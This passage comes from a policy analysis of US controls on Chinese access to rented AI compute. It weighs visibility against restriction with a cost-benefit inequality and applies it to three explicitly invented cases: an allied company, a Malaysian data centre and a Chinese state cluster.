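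He also points out that Chinese agencies and industry associations have opposed a return to American suppliers even when Washington relaxed its controls. This weakens his case against restriction, at least on visibility. If Beijing wants domestic chips whatever Washington does, leaving a rented cluster alone only delays the developer's move out of sight.

The length of that delay depends on the supply of replacement chips. The economist Haishi Li, quoted in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), expects the remote access rule to slow Chinese AI companies while giving their home market to Chinese chipmakers. Triolo says in the same article that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia and that domestic factories can't meet demand, though he thinks this could begin to change in 2027. At present, a developer that loses 10,000 rented chips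 will probably struggle to replace them with Huawei's. In two years it may be able to do so easily, in which case the same cut-off would slow training less and the government would lose more information.

Selling chips to China lets BIS keep collecting some information, including the buyer's name and the number of chips. The licence conditions in the Federal Register also require the buyer to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. None of the known conditions requires the buyer to report a training run, so BIS can calculate the largest run the chips allow but can't tell what the buyer did with them. This information is useful, but it alone probably doesn't justify selling several hundred thousand chips.

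### Restrictions and talks

A government can trade a restriction for a concession. In the 2025 truce, the United States shelved its plan to extend its blacklist to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China shelved its broad new controls on rare earths, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

The exchange shows that restrictions can be traded. Washington gained less than it might seem, though, because it gave up a new rule largely to remove controls that China had imposed in response. It did benefit when China also suspended an older ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

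That older ban became the first test of whether the remote access rule would damage the truce. The ban's suspension was due to end on 27 November 2026, eight days after the rule took effect, but China's Commerce Ministry extended it to 27 January 2027. The extension suggests that talks and restrictions can coexist for a while.

China's decision to extend the pause on its mineral export ban doesn't show that the rule was harmless. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that China had extended a suspension and kept its system of controls (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). The extension lasts only two months, and China still bans these exports to the American military. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) notes that Nvidia had reinstated Jensen Huang, with Trump's help, only hours before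 the extension. Huang opposes strict chip controls, so Beijing may have extended the pause partly because it saw his return as a sign that the rule wouldn't last.

Some analysts think a restriction could still end the talks. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics wrote in a note quoted by The Business Times that the rule could revive the dispute over technology if Beijing treats it as a new restriction. Washington describes it as closing a loophole. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the MATCH Act, a bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, would probably cross a "pretty big red line". Guo Shan of Hutong Research thinks the chances of talks on AI safety have already narrowed, but she blames the Nvidia scandal and the open quarrel in Washington. She says Chinese officials don't know whom they can talk to.

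A restriction is useful in bargaining only if the other side believes that the government would lift it. Officials can't credibly offer to lift a restriction they consider essential to security, so they should decide in advance which ones they would trade. BIS might be willing to raise one tenant's limit in return for usage records, for example, but not to delist a supplier to the Chinese army. Trump told Fox News in November that China might be allowed to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. If Beijing expects to get the chips anyway, it has less reason to offer anything for them.

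### A test for restricting

The three conflicts can go into a simple inequality. A government should restrict a run if

p × H > C + q × V

Here *p* is the chance that the restriction stops the run, and *H* is the harm that stopping it would avert. *C* is the direct damage the restriction does, including retaliation and losses to innocent customers. *q* is the chance that the restriction leaves the government unable to see later runs, and *V* is the value of seeing them. *H*, *C* and *V* have to be in the same unit, which can be arbitrary points.

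It helps to estimate *p* as *r* × *s*, where *r* is the chance that the report is right about the run and *s* is the chance that the restriction would stop the run if the report is right.

Take an invented case in which *r* is 80%, *s* is 50%, *H* is 100, *C* is 10, *q* is 50% and *V* is 40. The left side is 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40, and the right side is 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30, so the government should restrict. The table shows how far each invented number would have to move, with the others unchanged, to reverse the answer:

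| Assumption | Invented value | Answer reverses | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r*, the report is right | 80% | Below 60% | Down by a quarter |
| *s*, the restriction stops the run | 50% | Below 37.5% | Down by a quarter |
| *H*, harm averted | 100 | Below 75 | Down by a quarter |
| *q*, later runs go out of sight | 50% | Above 75% | Up by half |
| *V*, value of seeing them | 40 | Above 60 | Up by half |
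| *C*, direct cost | 10 | Above 20 | Doubled |

The answer is most sensitive to the three numbers on the left side, and officials can influence two of them. If they wait until the run is nearly over and *s* falls to 20%, the left side drops to 16 and they should leave the run alone. If their only evidence is an alarm from the earlier classifier, whose alarms were correct about one time in six, the left side is about 8, and the restriction would fail the test even if its direct cost were zero.

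They can also lower *q* by choosing a milder measure. Suppose the tenant may stay if it accepts a cap and hands over usage records, and *q* falls to 10%. The right side is then 14, so a 14% chance of stopping the run would be enough, compared with 30% before. However, the milder measure may also be less likely to stop the run.

*H* is the least reliable number. Most restrictions only delay a run, so *H* should include only the harm that the delay prevents, for instance by giving hospitals time to repair their software. If hospitals wouldn't use the time, *H* is small however dangerous the model is. *V* can also mislead, because cutting off one customer may drive away others. The result is only as good as the guesses behind it, but writing them down lets officials see which ones they disagree on.

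### Three invented reports

The three reports below are fictional, and so are all the points and probabilities. The rules and dates are those of December 2026.

| Decision | *p* | *H* | *C* | *q* | *V* | *p* × *H* | *C* + *q* × *V* | Restrict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the allied company's account | 90% | 10 | 20 | 60% | 60 | 9 | 56 | No |
| Refuse the Malaysian operator a licence | 6% | 60 | 5 | 70% | 20 | 3.6 | 19 | No |
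| Give that operator a licence with conditions | 5% | 60 | 1 | 5% | 20 | 3 | 2 | Yes, narrowly |
| Tighten equipment controls to stop the state cluster's current run | 1% | 150 | 15 | 10% | 10 | 1.5 | 16 | No |
| Tighten them to stop its next run | 20% | 150 | 15 | 10% | 10 | 30 | 16 | Yes |

**An allied company on an American cloud.** A company in an allied country has begun a 10^26 FLOP training run in a Virginia data centre. No American rule requires the provider to report the run, and the Stored Communications Act may prevent it from volunteering the customer's details. Officials probably learned of the run from the developer or its government, or from the European Commission if the company plans to sell the model in the EU.

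The size and purpose of the run are clear, so the government should first check who owns the company, who is paying for the run and who will receive the model. If these checks find nothing worrying, cutting the company off would almost certainly stop the run but prevent little harm. It would also confirm a fear that Allison and Triolo found in France, where AI experts had warned President Macron that American reporting rules could "reinforce American dominance". Other allied customers would look for another provider.

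The useful steps are cooperative. Officials can ask the ally to arrange joint tests before release, and they can help the provider protect the finished weights from theft. For later runs, Allison and Triolo suggest that developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information with each other. The American provider would confirm only that the customer had given notice.

The answer changes if a Chinese company turns out to be paying for the model. *H* would rise, and the ally would have its own reasons to intervene. But the remote access rule still wouldn't apply, because the chips are in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would fill that gap if the Senate passed it. Wise (2026) warns in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* that the bill could significantly disrupt cloud companies' compliance work.

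An exporter's customer checks show that a Malaysian data centre has been renting chips totalling 20 million TPP, equivalent to about 1,260 H100s, to a Chinese company's subsidiary since the summer. The chips would need more than six years to perform 10^26 FLOP, but in 90 days they could perform about 4 × 10^24, roughly what DeepSeek reported for V3. The subsidiary might be using them to train a good model, serve a chatbot or recommend videos.

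The operator is above the 12 million TPP threshold and needs a licence by 17 February, so BIS can ask about the tenant without revealing any particular suspicion. It should ask when heavy use began and request usage records. Meanwhile, Malaysian officials could count the chips. If some are missing, this becomes a smuggling case, and the host country should take the lead.

Refusing the licence fails the test by a wide margin, because a frontier run is unlikely and the tenant would probably take its work to China. BIS could instead grant a licence with conditions, which passes the test. It could cap the tenant at its present capacity, require monthly usage records and ask for notice before any single training job above 10^24 FLOP. A job of that size would occupy all the chips for about 23 days.

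Evidence of military work would justify a stronger response. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a May 2025 BIS policy statement on foreign companies that train models for organisations in China or other arms-embargoed countries. If a model could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, BIS may add the company to the Entity List.

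**A state cluster on domestic chips.** Suppose an intelligence agency reports that a Chinese state laboratory has 100,000 Huawei 910C chips and is about to train a large model. Together, the chips are roughly as fast as 80,000 H100s, enough for 10^26 FLOP in about 37 days if everything works. There is no foreign provider to question, account to close or pending licence to refuse.

A second, independent source is essential. Satellite images of the power supply could confirm the site's size but not the purpose of the run. Only a few people should see the original report, because even the number of chips might identify the source. They can still tell those responsible for defence to expect a strong model within a few months, without saying how they know.

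Measures short of sabotage probably wouldn't affect the current run, and one intelligence report provides far less certainty than sabotage would require. Controls on chipmaking equipment could affect the next run. They pass the test with a direct cost of 15 points, but they would fail if China's retaliation raised the cost to 30, because the right side would become 31. Lee's warning about the MATCH Act suggests that such retaliation is a serious possibility.

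The origin of the chips is also worth checking. If a foreign foundry made them to a Chinese design, the November rule gives officials another option, because its licence requirement for foundries depends on who designed the chip, as National Law Review explains. In talks with Beijing, American officials could propose that each side notify the other of very large state projects, without mentioning this one.

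### Signs that a response is failing

The clearest sign that monitoring is falling short is the appearance of an important foreign model whose training no record had pointed to. Officials can check for this each time such a model appears. If records pointed to only one of the last six beforehand, the government sees less than it thought and has been giving *V* too much weight. It should then either improve its sources or be more willing to impose restrictions.

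Restrictions on rented compute are probably being evaded if a tenant returns under another name, or if chip imports jump in a country without a licence requirement. The Commerce Secretary can add such a country to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman. Rental prices are another clue. If the financing documents are right, Moonshot agreed to pay about 350% above the American rate in August. A steep fall in that premium would mean that restricted chips were getting through, that Chinese ones had become good substitutes, or that demand had dropped. In the first two cases, a cut-off would be less likely to stop a training run.

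A restriction can also block more customers than intended. If data centres start turning away every customer with a Chinese connection, or most of the tenants they disconnect turn out to run recommender systems, the direct cost is higher than officials assumed, and clearer thresholds would help more than tougher enforcement.

If the talks fail, the cause will be harder to identify. On 25 November, the day after China extended its suspension, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, according to VOA. If China restores its minerals ban in January, officials will need to establish whether it is responding to the tariff or the chip rule, since lifting the wrong one would achieve little. The new Congress may make this more difficult. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told CNA that he expects more tit-for-tat measures once it convenes.

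Several dates in early 2027 are natural occasions for a review. The trade truce ends on 10 January, comments on the remote access rule close on 19 January and the minerals suspension ends on 27 January. The licence deadline for existing services is 17 February. BIS has 29 days between the close of comments and the licence deadline to clarify, for example, whether operators must add up the capacity they rent to separate Chinese tenants.

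BIS should act on some discoveries before the next review date. If it learns that a disconnected tenant was using the compute to recommend videos, it should license the service again within days and tell the data centre why, because other customers will be watching how long it takes.
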